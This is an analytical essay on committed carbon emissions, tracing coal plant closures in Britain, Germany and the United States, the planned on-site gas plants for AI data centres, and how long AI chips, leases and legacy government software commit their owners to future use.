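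Few British coal plants closed before they were 40 years old. Many large plants had opened between 1966 and 1972, so all of these had passed 40 by the end of 2012, when an estimate that assumed 40-year lifetimes would have shown few committed emissions left from British coal. Ratcliffe was 56 when it closed. Britain avoided more emissions by not building new plants than by closing old ones early. According to Carbon Brief, E.ON planned a new coal plant at Kingsnorth in Kent, postponed it in 2009 after protests, and cancelled it the next year. Britain opened no new coal capacity after 1986.

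The lack of new plants also left few owners with recent investments to protect. Coal mining employed more than 700,000 people in the 1950s but fewer than 50,000 by 1990, so most of the miners who might have fought for the plants had lost their jobs decades earlier. In 2015, the government promised to end coal power by 2025. Coal's share had already fallen to 22% by then, so the promise cannot have caused that fall, although it gave owners a reason not to invest in the remaining plants.

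### Germany: paying the owners

Germany had built new coal plants around 2010 and still had influential coal companies and unions. Coal supplied 31% of Germany's electricity in 2022. Two-thirds of that came from lignite, a soft brown coal that companies burn close to the mine because it holds so little energy for its weight. A 2020 law limits coal capacity to 17 GW by 2030 and ends coal power by 2038.

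The law treats hard coal and lignite differently. Owners of hard-coal plants could bid in auctions for payments to close, and plants still open after 2026 face closure without compensation. Auctions made little sense for lignite because two companies, RWE and LEAG, owned 90% of the capacity, and closing a lignite plant also means replanning the mine that feeds it. The government instead negotiated with the two companies and agreed to pay RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion.

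Payments like these can give a company an unfair advantage, so the EU's competition authority had to approve them. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024) sets out why Germany rejected cheaper options:

- **EU emission permits alone:** they would cut emissions somewhere in Europe, but not necessarily enough in Germany, and nobody could plan the order of closures.
- **A national minimum carbon price:** it would raise costs for German industry. A price set too low would act slowly, and one set too high could close many plants at once and threaten the electricity supply.
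- **Closure without compensation:** it would interfere more with the owners' property rights.

Germany also argued that more wind and solar power would not close lignite plants fast enough. Lignite is cheap to burn, so when renewables lower the electricity price, cleaner but more expensive gas plants tend to lose sales first. This fits the decision rule that a plant's avoidable cost determines whether it survives, however much CO2 it emits.

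In 2021 the European Commission doubted that the payments were justified. Germany had calculated the companies' lost profits by assuming that some plants would otherwise run for another 48 to 70 years, and by using carbon-price projections from 2018, although prices had since risen. Both assumptions raise the estimate of lost profits. The assumed lifetimes matter less than the carbon prices, because Germany discounted future profits by 7.5% a year, which makes €1 earned in 48 years worth about 3 cents today. An error in the carbon price also affects profits in the early years, which are discounted much less.

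Germany and RWE then agreed to finish closing RWE's plants in the Rhineland by 2030 for the same €2.6 billion, with a new calculation of lost profits. The Commission approved the aid in December 2023. Modern Power Systems' *EC approves compensation for early phase-out of coal* summarises the central argument, which was that RWE would not close profitable plants without an incentive. The Commission also judged that the climate benefit outweighed any harm to competition, according to EU Reporter's *Commission approves €2.6 billion state aid to RWE for early closure* (2023).

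The later LEAG agreement relies less on forecasts. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*, the first stage covers definite costs such as support for workers and extra work to restore the mines. Officials will use a formula to calculate lost profits only when each plant closes, between 2028 and 2038. If carbon prices have made a plant unprofitable by then, taxpayers should owe much less for it.

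Germany also had a recent reason to settle, because its Constitutional Court had found the law on closing nuclear plants partly unconstitutional for not compensating owners adequately. In 2021 the government agreed to pay €2.4 billion. Lexxion's *The European Commission's opening decision in the German lignite phase-out case* argues that the Commission gave this experience too little weight, though the article draws on a legal opinion written for LEAG. Investment treaties can also let foreign owners seek compensation through international arbitration instead of national courts. The threat of a claim can slow a closure or raise its cost even if the owner never wins.

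### The United States: markets, then federal orders

For many years, American coal plants closed without a national deadline. Today Headline's *States, enviro groups fight Trump plan to keep dirty…* reports that coal's share of US power fell from nearly half in 2011 to 15% in 2024. It cites energy experts who say the main reason was competition from cheaper gas and renewables. Coal industry groups and many Republicans instead blame state climate rules.

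In May 2025 the federal government began ordering plants to stay available after their planned closing dates. It used Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act of 1935, which lets the Energy Department direct the power system in an emergency for up to 90 days at a time. Between 2000 and June 2025 the department had used this power for only 20 events, more than half of them involving weather. POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* (2026) lists six plants that, as of April 2026, were under orders to delay retirement.

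| Plant | State | Capacity | First order |
|---|---|---|---|
| J.H. Campbell | Michigan | 1,420 MW | May 2025 |
| Eddystone, units 3 and 4 | Pennsylvania | 760 MW | May 2025 |
| Centralia, unit 2 | Washington | 730 MW | December 2025 |
| Schahfer, units 17 and 18 | Indiana | 847 MW | December 2025 |
| Culley, unit 2 | Indiana | 103 MW | December 2025 |
| Craig, unit 1 | Colorado | 446 MW | December 2025 |

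The coal plants in the table total about 3.5 GW. POWER magazine reports 4.4 GW of coal, but its total includes Eddystone, which burns gas and oil, and uses a higher capacity for Campbell than most other reports do.

The Energy Department claims a much larger effect. More than 17 GW of coal capacity due to close was still available in 2025, the department says in FOX 17's *Energy Department orders Michigan coal plant to remain available* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with government statistics, which show that owners postponed or cancelled 5.9 GW of closures that year. The larger figure may include plants due to close in later years. By either figure, the orders cover only part of the delayed capacity, and owners chose to delay most of the rest.

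Owners and officials give rising electricity demand as a reason for keeping plants open, and data centres account for part of the rise. POWER's *Federal Grid Interventions Enter a Second Phase as DOE Extends Emergency Orders* (2025) describes a US Department of Energy forecast that 104 GW of plants able to run on demand could retire by 2030, while companies add only 22 GW of comparable capacity. The department warned that the risk of blackouts could then rise a hundredfold. But it also projected a 34-fold rise if no plants retired, so retirements explain only part of the increase.

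Opponents say nobody needed these particular plants. Michigan's regulators and the regional grid operator had approved Campbell's closure after long reviews. Eddystone did run during the summer of 2025. POWER's *Winter Reliability Concerns Spur Fresh DOE Intervention for PJM, MISO* (2025) reports that the department credits it with more than 26,000 megawatt-hours during heat waves, equivalent to about 34 hours at full power. A few such hours can be valuable if they prevent a blackout, and keeping a plant available for them adds much less to committed emissions than running it as before.

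A federal appeals court threw out the Department of Energy's first order to keep the Campbell coal plant available on 11 September 2026. The court found no emergency in the legal sense and called the law a "limited backstop mechanism", according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027* (2026). The department asked the full court to rehear the case and in November issued its seventh order for the plant, lasting until 12 February 2027.

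By the end of June 2026, keeping Campbell open had cost its owner, Consumers Energy, $259 million more than the $239 million the plant earned. Some of that may be one-off spending, since the company had been preparing to close the plant and had to arrange new fuel contracts, rehire workers and catch up on maintenance. The net cost averages about $640,000 a day, close to the figure environmental groups quote in CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open*. The groups also estimate that orders to keep fossil-fuel plants open in six states have cost electricity customers more than $600 million.

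### What would be lost, and by whom?

Tong and colleagues estimated that the world's CO2-emitting equipment was worth about $22 trillion in 2018, after depreciation. Power plants and factories accounted for more than three-quarters of committed emissions but less than a quarter of this value, while transport accounted for a larger share of the value than of the emissions.

| | Committed emissions | Asset value | Value per tonne of CO2 |
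|---|---|---|---|
| Power and industry | 519 Gt | about $5 trillion | about $10 |
| Transport | 64 Gt | about $15 trillion | about $230 |

Scrapping power plants and factories would therefore destroy far less wealth per tonne than scrapping cars and trucks. Tong and colleagues conclude that early retirement should start with power and industry, provided clean replacements are affordable. Nearly half of the committed emissions in those two sectors are in China.

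The $10 figure measures what owners and lenders would lose, not the cost to society, and it leaves out the cost of replacement power or goods. Compensation can be higher, because owners may also ask for future profits. Germany calculated that closing some of RWE's plants would save 51 million tonnes of emissions. Dividing the €2.6 billion payment by that gives about €51 per tonne, but the payment covers more plants than the calculation does, so the true figure should be lower. The cost per tonne could rise again if other companies used the emission permits that RWE no longer needs, which is why Germany plans to cancel some permits.

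*Committed emissions from existing and planned power plants and asset stranding* (Pfeiffer, Hepburn and colleagues, 2018) estimated that about 20% of the world's fossil-fuel generating capacity would have to be stranded to meet the Paris Agreement's goals, even if nobody built another plant. The estimate compares the 300 Gt mentioned earlier with an allowance of about 240 Gt for electricity, so it depends on the power sector's share of the carbon budget, which is disputed. Completing the plants planned at the time would have added about 270 Gt, raising the excess from about 60 Gt to about 330 Gt.

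The loss sometimes falls on taxpayers or electricity customers rather than the owner. German taxpayers are compensating RWE and LEAG. In Britain the owners of old plants received no comparable payment, but customers paid more for electricity. Green and Staffell calculate that higher carbon prices raised wholesale prices by £18 per megawatt-hour, or 40%, between 2012 and 2019, although cheaper fuel mostly offset the increase. American customers are paying to keep open plants that their owners wanted to close.

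### Do renewables create their own defenders?

People who lose money or jobs when a plant closes usually know who they are, while the benefits of closing it are spread across the world. Jonas Meckling and colleagues argued in 2015 that governments can offset this imbalance by supporting clean industries first, because companies and workers who depend on wind and solar power will then lobby for stricter climate policy. The World Resources Institute's *Breaking Carbon Lock-In through Innovation and Decline* traces Germany's solar lobby to public research money, which brought together scientists, entrepreneurs and environmental groups. Later subsidies added manufacturers, installers and customers, and the growing coalition won further support.

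Britain has kept some subsidies for low-carbon electricity and cut others. Its contracts that guarantee a price for this electricity began in 2014 under a coalition government and continued under Conservative and Labour ones. In September 2024 they supported another 131 projects. But the households and installers that benefited from a different set of subsidies were unable to stop the government from cutting them in 2016, and solar installations then stalled. In the United States, Congress cut tax credits for solar, wind and batteries in 2025, when those industries were larger than they had ever been.

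The success of renewables can also provoke opposition. The World Resources Institute describes how energy companies and grid operators responded by supporting lower incentives for them and rules that favour plants able to run on demand. Wansleben writes that the German Christian Democrats had accepted the energy transition in the 2010s but later weakened their commitment to it. He agrees that powerful alliances have formed around renewables, sometimes including former fossil-fuel companies. But he doubts that groups lobbying for a technology can deliver what the whole system needs, such as new grids and a fair division of the costs.

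Most of this evidence comes from individual countries. Renewables also became much cheaper while their coalitions grew, which would have made support for them easier to maintain even without a lobby. The cases show that new industries can win political fights, especially early on, but not that political support for them lasts when a hostile government takes office.

A coalition can also form to protect the wrong replacement. Since 2006, companies in Ontario, Canada, have built more than 9 GW of gas plants under contracts to supply power, and they expect much of this capacity to last 30 years. Switching from coal to gas reduced emissions, but it also gave the plants' owners an interest in keeping gas in the province's energy plans.

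### How well does the theory fit?

Unruh's account fits Germany best. Companies, unions, mines and property law all made lignite plants harder to close, and the government had to negotiate with the owners because the plants were still profitable. It also helps explain why gas was the first fuel to displace British coal, since gas plants suited the existing grid and power companies and little else had to change.

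Unruh's theory fits the later British closures less well. Coal had dominated the country's electricity for a century, yet it lost most of its remaining share in four years. The plants were old, the mines had mostly closed and cheaper gas was available, so coal had already lost much of the support he describes. The theory can explain the decline afterwards, but it includes no measure of support that someone could have used to predict the date.

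Britain and Germany come close to the test proposed earlier, which compares places with similar conditions but fossil-fuel industries of different political strength. Both countries had the same EU permit market and air-pollution rules. Britain ended coal power in 2024, while Germany's law allows it until 2038. But German plants were newer and many burned cheap local lignite, so we cannot attribute the whole 14-year difference to politics.

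In the American case, groups that Unruh expected to act together disagreed. Campbell's owner and state regulators wanted to close the plant, but federal officials kept it open. Earlier closures had gone ahead despite the coal industry's lobbying because other sources of power were cheaper. Political support for coal was strong enough to delay closures, but each delay cost money.

Some delays will be easier to reverse than others. An emergency order expires after 90 days unless the department renews it. But West Virginia's governor says that Appalachian Power will spend $7.5 billion upgrading its coal plants through 2050, according to The Vanguard USA. Any money the company has spent by the time federal policy next changes will be a sunk cost.

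## How much CO2 is the power supply for AI data centres committing?

Demand from data centres is one reason owners give for keeping old coal plants open, and it has started a rush to build new gas plants. Many of these would be behind-the-meter plants, which stand on the customer's site and supply it without going through the grid. The approach was rare in 2024, when Elon Musk's company xAI brought gas turbines on trailers to its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. By June 2026 developers had announced about 90 GW of behind-the-meter capacity, 92% of it since the start of 2025. These figures come from *Bypassing the Grid* by Michael Thomas, who runs Cleanview, a company that tracks American power and data-centre projects.

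### Why developers build their own plants

A new data centre in northern Virginia can wait seven years for a grid connection. In Ohio, the utility AEP stopped signing agreements with new data centres in March 2023 and did not resume until July 2025. Large customers in Texas were asking to connect about 226 GW in late 2025, up from 63 GW a year earlier.

Developers lose a lot of revenue while they wait for power. Thomas estimates that an AI data centre earns $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt. A simple gas plant costs about $1.4 billion per gigawatt, based on the price Martos (2026) uses in an analysis for Global Energy Monitor. The data centre would earn that much in six or seven weeks, although much of its revenue has to pay for chips and other costs. A developer who can open even one year earlier by building a power plant therefore has good reason to build it, even if it will be useful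 for only a few years.

The most efficient gas plants, called combined-cycle plants, are hard to get. They use the hot exhaust from a gas turbine to make steam, which drives a second turbine. Three manufacturers control about 80% of the market for the largest and most efficient gas turbines, and some customers must wait until the early 2030s. Only one of the 59 data centres in Thomas's report plans to use these heavy-duty turbines. The others are buying smaller turbines, piston engines, fuel cells and refurbished engines from Boeing 747s. One developer placed a $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that has never sold a generator.

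This shortage raises emissions. *The Power Behind AI* (Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues, 2026), a report by the campaign group Environmental Integrity Project, uses emission rates of about 390 kg of greenhouse gases per megawatt-hour for a combined-cycle plant, 440 kg for an engine and 600 kg for a simple-cycle turbine, which has no steam stage and so wastes its exhaust heat. Martos found that engines and simple-cycle turbines make up nearly half of the gas capacity proposed for American data centres, compared with 17% of other gas projects worldwide.

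### How much will developers build?

Cleanview's count has grown with every update. *Bypassing the Grid*, the first edition of Thomas's report, found 56 GW at 46 data centres in February 2026. In August the count was 97 GW at about 60 data centres, according to *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026), an AFP article in Khaleej Times. By October it was more than 115 GW, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026).

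Other trackers use different definitions. Martos counts 189 GW in mid-2026, including plants that mainly serve data centres without being on the same site. She counts another 189 GW of planned American gas plants that would not power data centres directly, though some would supply them through the grid. S&P Global (2026) found only 156.9 GW of planned fossil-fuel capacity of all kinds, which had grown by 1% in the second quarter after two years of double-digit quarterly increases.

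Most of these plants have not been built. In June, Thomas found 2 GW operating, three-quarters of it at xAI's sites, and 1.1 GW of generating equipment under construction. Another 32 GW had permits, and the remaining 53 GW had only been announced or was in early planning. Newsroom America's later figures, also from Cleanview, are 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction. Part of the increase may come from a change in what Cleanview counts as construction. Thomas (2026) wrote in October, in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled since June, which would make it only about 4 GW.

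Thomas estimates in Human Progress' *US data centers are driving a surge in gas fired power projects* that around 30% of proposed American gas projects have historically reached operation. At that rate, 29 GW of the 97 GW planned would be built. Haubert (2026), in *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*, gives a similar figure from the data company Enverus, which expects on-site plants to serve 22.5 GW of new data-centre demand between 2026 and 2030. Both figures are uncertain. The completion rate could now be higher than 30% because more buyers will pay heavily for speed, or lower because developers face longer waits for turbines.

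Project Matador in Texas shows that a permit does not guarantee construction. Its developer, Fermi America, has permission to install 90 gas turbines with up to 6 GW of capacity. But Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that satellite images showed no noticeable construction for months, because Fermi had no tenant and could not raise money without one. Elsewhere, New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for one of OpenAI's data centres, and a project in New Jersey struggled to get an air permit. Cleanview estimated in June that between 5 and 13 GW of on-site capacity would be running by the end of 2027, depending on delays like these.

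Politics has slowed some projects and may be speeding up others. Texas, which has more of the planned plants than any other state, stopped approving permits for data-centre gas plants for about two months in 2026. Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* reports that the state permitted about 5 GW within a week of resuming approvals in November, bringing its total to about 26 GW. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new pause but says she has no power to stop data centres that already have permits, which gives developers a reason to apply before she takes office in January. Cleanview expects the state to approve another 4 to 8 GW by then.

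### From gigawatts to tonnes

The average gas plant in Davis and Socolow's study commits 83 million tonnes of CO2 per gigawatt over 40 years. Multiplying that by the 97 GW in Cleanview's August count gives about 8 billion tonnes.

That figure assumes that the plants run at 35% of capacity, which is too low for data centres that operate day and night. Assuming 70% instead doubles the commitment to 16 Gt. The plants are unlikely to reach 100%, because developers install spare generators in case some fail. But Davis and Socolow's plants emit 659 kg of CO2 per megawatt-hour, more than any of the three types that Bird and colleagues describe. Dividing the total emissions that Bird and colleagues estimate by the output they assume gives an average of about 480 kg per megawatt-hour for the planned plants. The table uses that lower rate from the third row on.

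| Assumptions for 97 GW | Committed CO2 | Compared with the 658 Gt from equipment in use in 2018 | Compared with the 150 Gt budget for 1.5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gas plant, 40 years | 8 Gt | 1.2% | 5% |
| The same at 70% of capacity | 16 Gt | 2.4% | 11% |
| 70% of capacity and 480 kg per MWh | 11.4 Gt | 1.7% | 8% |
| The same, but engines last 15 years | 9.7 Gt | 1.5% | 6% |
| The same, but every plant lasts 15 years | 4.3 Gt | 0.7% | 3% |
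| 40-year lives, but developers build only 30% | 3.4 Gt | 0.5% | 2% |

A 15-year life for engines makes only a modest difference because engines are less than a quarter of the capacity that Martos counts for data centres. The share of planned plants that developers build matters far more. If a commitment begins when a plant starts operating, only the 4.9 GW already running would count, and it commits about 0.6 Gt over 40 years at the lower emission rate. Adding the 15.8 GW reported as under construction raises the total to 2.4 Gt.

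These are large amounts for one industry in one country, but small compared with the world's other commitments. The coal plants that opened worldwide in 2025 alone total 97 GW and commit about 16 Gt by the same method. Even 11.4 Gt would cause about 0.005 °C of warming. The share of the 1.5 °C budget looks larger mainly because little of the budget is left.

All these figures are gross, meaning they don't subtract the CO2 that grid plants would emit to supply the same electricity. A data centre that could not build its own plant might draw from the grid, where nuclear and renewable plants supply about 40% of electricity and fossil fuels most of the rest. The extra CO2 from on-site gas is the on-site plant's emissions minus the grid emissions it avoids, which depend on which grid plants would run more to meet the demand.

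### Why estimates of yearly emissions differ

Published estimates of these plants' annual emissions range from 200 million tonnes to about 600 million. The lowest is in AFP's article, which says Cleanview's 97 GW would "easily top" 200 million tonnes even on very conservative assumptions. *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026) reports a Bloomberg News analysis that puts the figure at 318 million. Bird and colleagues give 662 million short tons, or about 600 million tonnes.

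| Estimate | Capacity | Running rate | Emissions per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khaleej Times | 97 GW | not stated | over 200 million tonnes |
| Day and Chediak | 126 GW | 60% | 318 million tonnes |
| Bird and colleagues | 143 GW | 100%, or the permitted maximum | 600 million tonnes |

Both of the higher estimates are equivalent to about 480 kg per megawatt-hour, so differences in capacity and running rate explain the whole gap between them. AFP does not explain its calculation, but at the same emission rate, 97 GW would emit 200 million tonnes by running at 49% of capacity. If AFP assumed this, Bird and colleagues' total is three times AFP's because they count about one and a half times as much capacity and assume it runs about twice as much.

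Bird and colleagues' figure is best read as an upper limit. For plants with permit documents, they used the "potential to emit", a legal measure that assumes a plant runs as much as its permit allows. For the rest, they assumed that the plants run every hour of the year. Half of the projects had not yet applied for an air permit in April 2026, and plants with final permits accounted for only a fifth of the estimated emissions.

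Bloomberg's assumption of 60% is closer to how plants usually run. Its 318 million tonnes would add about 21% to the American power sector's 2025 emissions of 1,485 million tonnes. But Bloomberg also assumes that developers build everything they have proposed. If they build 30% of that, the addition falls to about 95 million tonnes, or 6%.

### Emissions beyond the planned plants

On-site gas plants are only part of AI's effect on the climate. Öko-Institut's *Climate Divide Data Centers* estimates that data centres worldwide caused at least 170 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, mostly from power plants that supply the grid, and that this could rise to 529 million. *From Gigabytes to Gigatons*, a 2026 study of China, projects that the country's data centres will release 3.2 Gt (range 1.4 to 7.9 Gt) between 2024 and 2050.

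MIT Sloan cites projections from the climate simulator En-ROADS that direct emissions from AI and data centres will cause around a tenth of a degree of warming by 2100. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 Gt of CO2, that would take about 220 Gt, roughly 20 times the 11.4 Gt in the table. Much of that warming would therefore have to come from existing grid plants, or from plants that nobody has proposed yet, which commitment accounting does not cover.

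AI could also increase emissions by making fossil fuels cheaper to produce. Oil companies use AI to find deposits and recover more from existing fields. Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026) describes a study led by Holly Alpine and Will Alpine, former Microsoft employees who now campaign on the issue, with researchers from Purdue University. They ran 64 scenarios in a model of the world economy to estimate how AI's productivity gains in fossil fuels and renewables would change energy markets.

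The added emissions were 1% to 5% of the global energy sector's 2024 total, or very roughly 0.4 to 1.9 Gt a year. That is 3 to 13 times the International Energy Agency's estimate of current data centre emissions. Emissions fell only in scenarios where AI brought no productivity gain to fossil fuels. The result depends on how much AI helps each industry, which nobody has yet measured well. The model also does not estimate whether AI might speed up breakthroughs such as fusion or long-lasting energy storage. The American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry group, disputes that producing more energy conflicts with cutting emissions.

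Even if the study is right, a count of power plants and vehicles would not capture the effect directly. Cheaper oil would show up in the count only when people bought more cars or drove them further, and the count would not link those emissions to AI.

### Is on-site gas a temporary bridge?

Some developers describe their gas plants as a bridge that will supply the data centre until the grid connection arrives. If they are right, assuming a 40-year lifetime overstates the committed emissions. The table uses a hypothetical one-gigawatt plant that emits 480 kg of CO2 per megawatt-hour and runs at 70% of capacity for its first five years.

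| What happens after five years | Total CO2 |
|---|---|
| The owner scraps the plant | 15 million tonnes |
| It becomes a backup and runs at 5% of capacity for 35 years | 22 million tonnes |
| It sells power to the grid and runs at 35% for 35 years | 66 million tonnes |
| It keeps running at 70% for 35 years | 118 million tonnes |

A real bridge would therefore cut the commitment by more than 80%, even if the plant stayed on site as a backup.

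Several projects fit this description. Meta's data centre in El Paso, Texas, will run on 366 MW of gas generators, without a grid connection, for its first five years. The local utility will then probably seek to connect the generators to its network. Vantage, a data-centre company, runs a site in Virginia entirely on its own turbines but plans to connect it to the grid eventually. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, the turbines can become a backup once the grid connection is large and reliable enough. By contrast, two of the largest campuses, in West Virginia and Utah, would generate all their own power and have no utility connection.

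The known contracts give the bridge argument some support, since they are much shorter than 40 years. The pipeline company Williams will supply another Meta data centre, in Ohio, under a ten-year agreement, and the computing company Nebius has signed a ten-year deal for fuel cells. But a plant can keep running after its contract ends. After ten years, a turbine that can last 40 has three-quarters of its life left, and its construction cost is sunk. A short depreciation period would also be weak evidence of early closure, since it is only an accounting choice. Permits limit pollution, and the records Bird and colleagues reviewed for similar plants allow year-round operation, far more than a backup needs.

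When the grid connection arrives, the owner will compare the cost of running the plant with the price of grid electricity. Power Magazine's *Speed-to-Power* (2026), an industry commentary, projects a gas price of $3–5 per million British thermal units. At that price, and with Bird and colleagues' efficiency figures, fuel alone would cost $32–53 per megawatt-hour in a simple-cycle turbine and $23–38 in a combined-cycle plant. Simple-cycle turbines emit the most while they run, but their higher fuel cost may also make them the easiest to replace. On a grid with plenty of efficient plants, they are likely to be among the first to stop.

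Local rules can strengthen or weaken that incentive. AEP's terms in Ohio require data centres to pay for 12 years for at least 85% of the grid capacity they request, whether they use it or not, which makes it wasteful to keep running a private plant as well. Texas lets its grid operator disconnect large customers when electricity is scarce, so a data centre there has good reason to keep its own generators ready. A carbon price would have little effect while no alternative exists. At $100 per tonne, it would cost a plant running all year about $420,000 per megawatt, or around 4% of what the data centre earns.

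Operators also replace AI chips much sooner than power plants. If each set of chips lasts five years, a 40-year plant could power eight sets in turn. Replacing the chips does not close the plant, because the new ones still need electricity and the site's gas supply and generators make it a convenient place to install them. If demand for AI falls, the plant may lose its only customer. A plant with a grid connection can sell its power to others, but a remote plant without one may become a stranded asset.

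A data centre that joins the grid may be able to sell its gas turbines to another developer who is still waiting for a connection. Its own emissions from on-site gas would end, but the turbines' remaining committed emissions would move with them. Fermi, for example, bought three used gas turbines from an industrial site in New Jersey, along with six new ones that another company had ordered for a gas export project. GE Vernova says it can install one of its trailer-mounted turbines in 14 days.

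## Can commitment accounting be applied to infrastructure that depends on AI?

The formula for committed emissions works for any machine that burns fuel, including a gas turbine that powers a data centre. It is less clear what to count for AI-dependent infrastructure, meaning the physical, software and organisational systems that need AI models, and the computing that runs them, to operate normally. Like Davis and Socolow's count, a count of this infrastructure would need to record when each item started operating, how long it should last, how much it does each year, and when it closed.

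Company accounts supply many of the starting dates. A company begins to depreciate a server (spread its cost over its expected years of use) when the server is ready to run. The newsletter writer Sean (2026) reports in *Purchase Commitments, Explained* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had $145 billion of assets still under construction or assembly at the end of September 2026. Commitment accounting would leave these assets out, just as it leaves out a half-built power plant.

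Company accounts are less useful for finding closing dates. In late 2024, Amazon retired some servers and networking equipment early and took a charge of about $920 million, but that figure doesn't show how many machines it retired or how old they were. Davis and Socolow, by contrast, had opening and closing dates for 5,841 generators.

The yearly amount is the hardest of the four to define. A tonne of CO2 does the same damage whichever plant releases it. We could measure a chip's work in calculations or electricity, but the same chip might be used to write advertisements in the morning and check hospital scans in the afternoon. Counting both uses equally would measure how much computing people do rather than how much they depend on it.

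### How long do AI chips last?

In the first half of the 2020s, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft raised the expected life of their servers from three or four years to six, according to theCUBE Research. Later changes lengthened some estimates and shortened others. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* and Behind the Balance Sheet quote the companies' filings.

| Company | Earlier life | Newer life |
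|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6 years | 5 years for some equipment, from January 2025 |
| Meta | 4–5 years | 5.5 years for most equipment, from 2025 |
| Oracle | 5 years | 6 years, from its 2025 financial year |

Amazon attributed the shorter life to the faster pace of technology, particularly AI. Meta's longer life reduced its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion, according to Hudson Labs. The two companies may use their servers differently, but opposite changes in the same year suggest that a server's official life is partly an accounting choice, like the "book life" of a power plant.

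Critics think even five years is too long a lifetime for AI hardware. One of them, Brightman, argues that it becomes obsolete much sooner (Fortune, 2026). He considers an asset obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, running costs and cost of capital. SiliconANGLE (2025) argues instead that chips bought for the most demanding training can do other work later, and expects official lifetimes to shrink only from six years to five.

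Part of this disagreement is about what "obsolete" means. Suppose a chip costs $30,000, or $6,000 a year over five years, plus $2,000 a year for electricity and upkeep. If its revenue falls to $5,000 a year, it no longer covers its full annual cost of $8,000, so it is obsolete by Brightman's test. But the owner has already paid for the chip and still gains $3,000 a year by running it, just as the owner of an old coal plant may gain by keeping it open.

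A shortage of electricity can change that decision, because an old chip uses power that a new one could use instead. If a new chip in its place would earn $4,000 a year after all its costs, including its purchase price, the owner will replace the old one even though it still makes money. Owners may therefore keep chips longer once data centres no longer have to wait for power.

The dispute matters more to shareholders than to commitment accounting. Equipment with evenly spread ages has, on average, half its lifetime left, so a stock of chips that last five years has 2.5 years of output left at the present rate. That figure is 1.5 years if the chips last three years and 3 years if they last six, compared with 20 years for power plants that last 40.

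Fast growth makes the stock of chips younger. Suppose a company buys 1,000 chips in the middle of one year, each with a five-year life, and doubles its purchases every year after that. At the end of the fifth year, its chips have an average of 3.7 years left. Alphabet's capital spending, which also covers buildings, has grown at a similar rate, from $63.6 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $132 billion in the same months of 2026. However fast purchases grow, the average cannot exceed five years.

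Chips alone therefore commit their owners to little future use. They are more like cars than power plants. If cars last 15 years, the cars in a fleet have on average only 7.5 years left, and the fleet persists mainly because drivers replace old cars with similar ones.

### Buildings, leases and power contracts

Data centre buildings last much longer than the chips inside them. Amazon depreciates its buildings over as many as 40 years. But a data centre can house servers that do no AI work, so a building's remaining life is only an upper limit on how long AI will use it.

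Many companies rent their data centres. American data-centre leases have traditionally lasted 10 to 15 years, according to *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (Moody's, 2026). Moody's, a credit-rating agency, finds that AI is leading companies to sign shorter leases, closer to the life of the equipment, with options to renew. But long leases remain common. Oracle's newer ones generally run for 15 to 19 years, according to *AI data-center race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (The Spokesman-Review, 2026).

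Power contracts can last as long as leases. Alphabet's energy agreements run for 3 to 26 years, and the last obligations end in 2054. They generally require Alphabet to pay for a minimum amount of energy even if it uses less ("take-or-pay"), and to pay substantial fees if it ends a contract early. Meta has clean-energy contracts of 9 to 25 years with no fixed volume, so it doesn't give a total for them.

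The table compares these layers with old government software, the best available guide to how long AI software might last.

| Layer | Lifetime or contract length | Years left if ages are evenly spread | What can end it early |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips and servers | 4–6 years | 2–3 | A more profitable chip |
| Power contracts (Alphabet) | 3–26 years | 1.5–13 | A termination fee |
| Leases (Oracle) | Mostly 15–19 years | 7.5–9.5 | An agreement with the landlord |
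| Buildings (Amazon) | Up to 40 years | Up to 20 | Sale, conversion or demolition |
| Old government software | 23–60 years so far | Unknown, because it is still running | A funded replacement |

The third column understates what remains on the newest leases. Many have not started yet, so their whole term is still ahead.

### Old software on new computers

Software can outlive many generations of the computers it runs on. A July 2025 report from the US Government Accountability Office, *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems*, reviews 69 old federal computer systems and identifies the 11 most in need of replacement. Those 11 were 23 to 60 years old and together cost about $754 million a year to run. One of the Treasury's tax systems was 51 years old, but its oldest hardware had been in place for six months.

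The next table shows four of the 11 systems, with the agencies' estimates of what replacing them would cost and save. The last column is the cost divided by the yearly saving.

| What the system does | Age | Age of oldest hardware | Replacement cost | Yearly saving | Years to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manages defence contracts | 60 years | 2 years | $60–90 million | $0.9–2.6 million | 23–103 |
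| Runs clinics and patient records for the Indian Health Service | 55 years | 1 year | $4.0–5.9 billion | Not calculated | Unknown |
| Checks identities from biometric data | 30 years | 13 years | $630 million | About $24 million | 26 |
| Helps operate dams and power plants | 23 years | 23 years | $6.7 million | $0.75 million | 9 |

An agency that looked only at its budget would have little reason to replace the first or third system, much as an owner has little reason to replace a coal plant that is cheap to run. The agencies also expect benefits beyond the savings, such as better security. But GAO's Dave Hinchman says in WLRN's *Old government tech poses cybersecurity risks, warns GAO official* (2026) that managers struggle to justify spending money on replacing a system rather than on other needs. His example is the tax agency's main file on individual taxpayers, which dates from 1970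 and is still in use.

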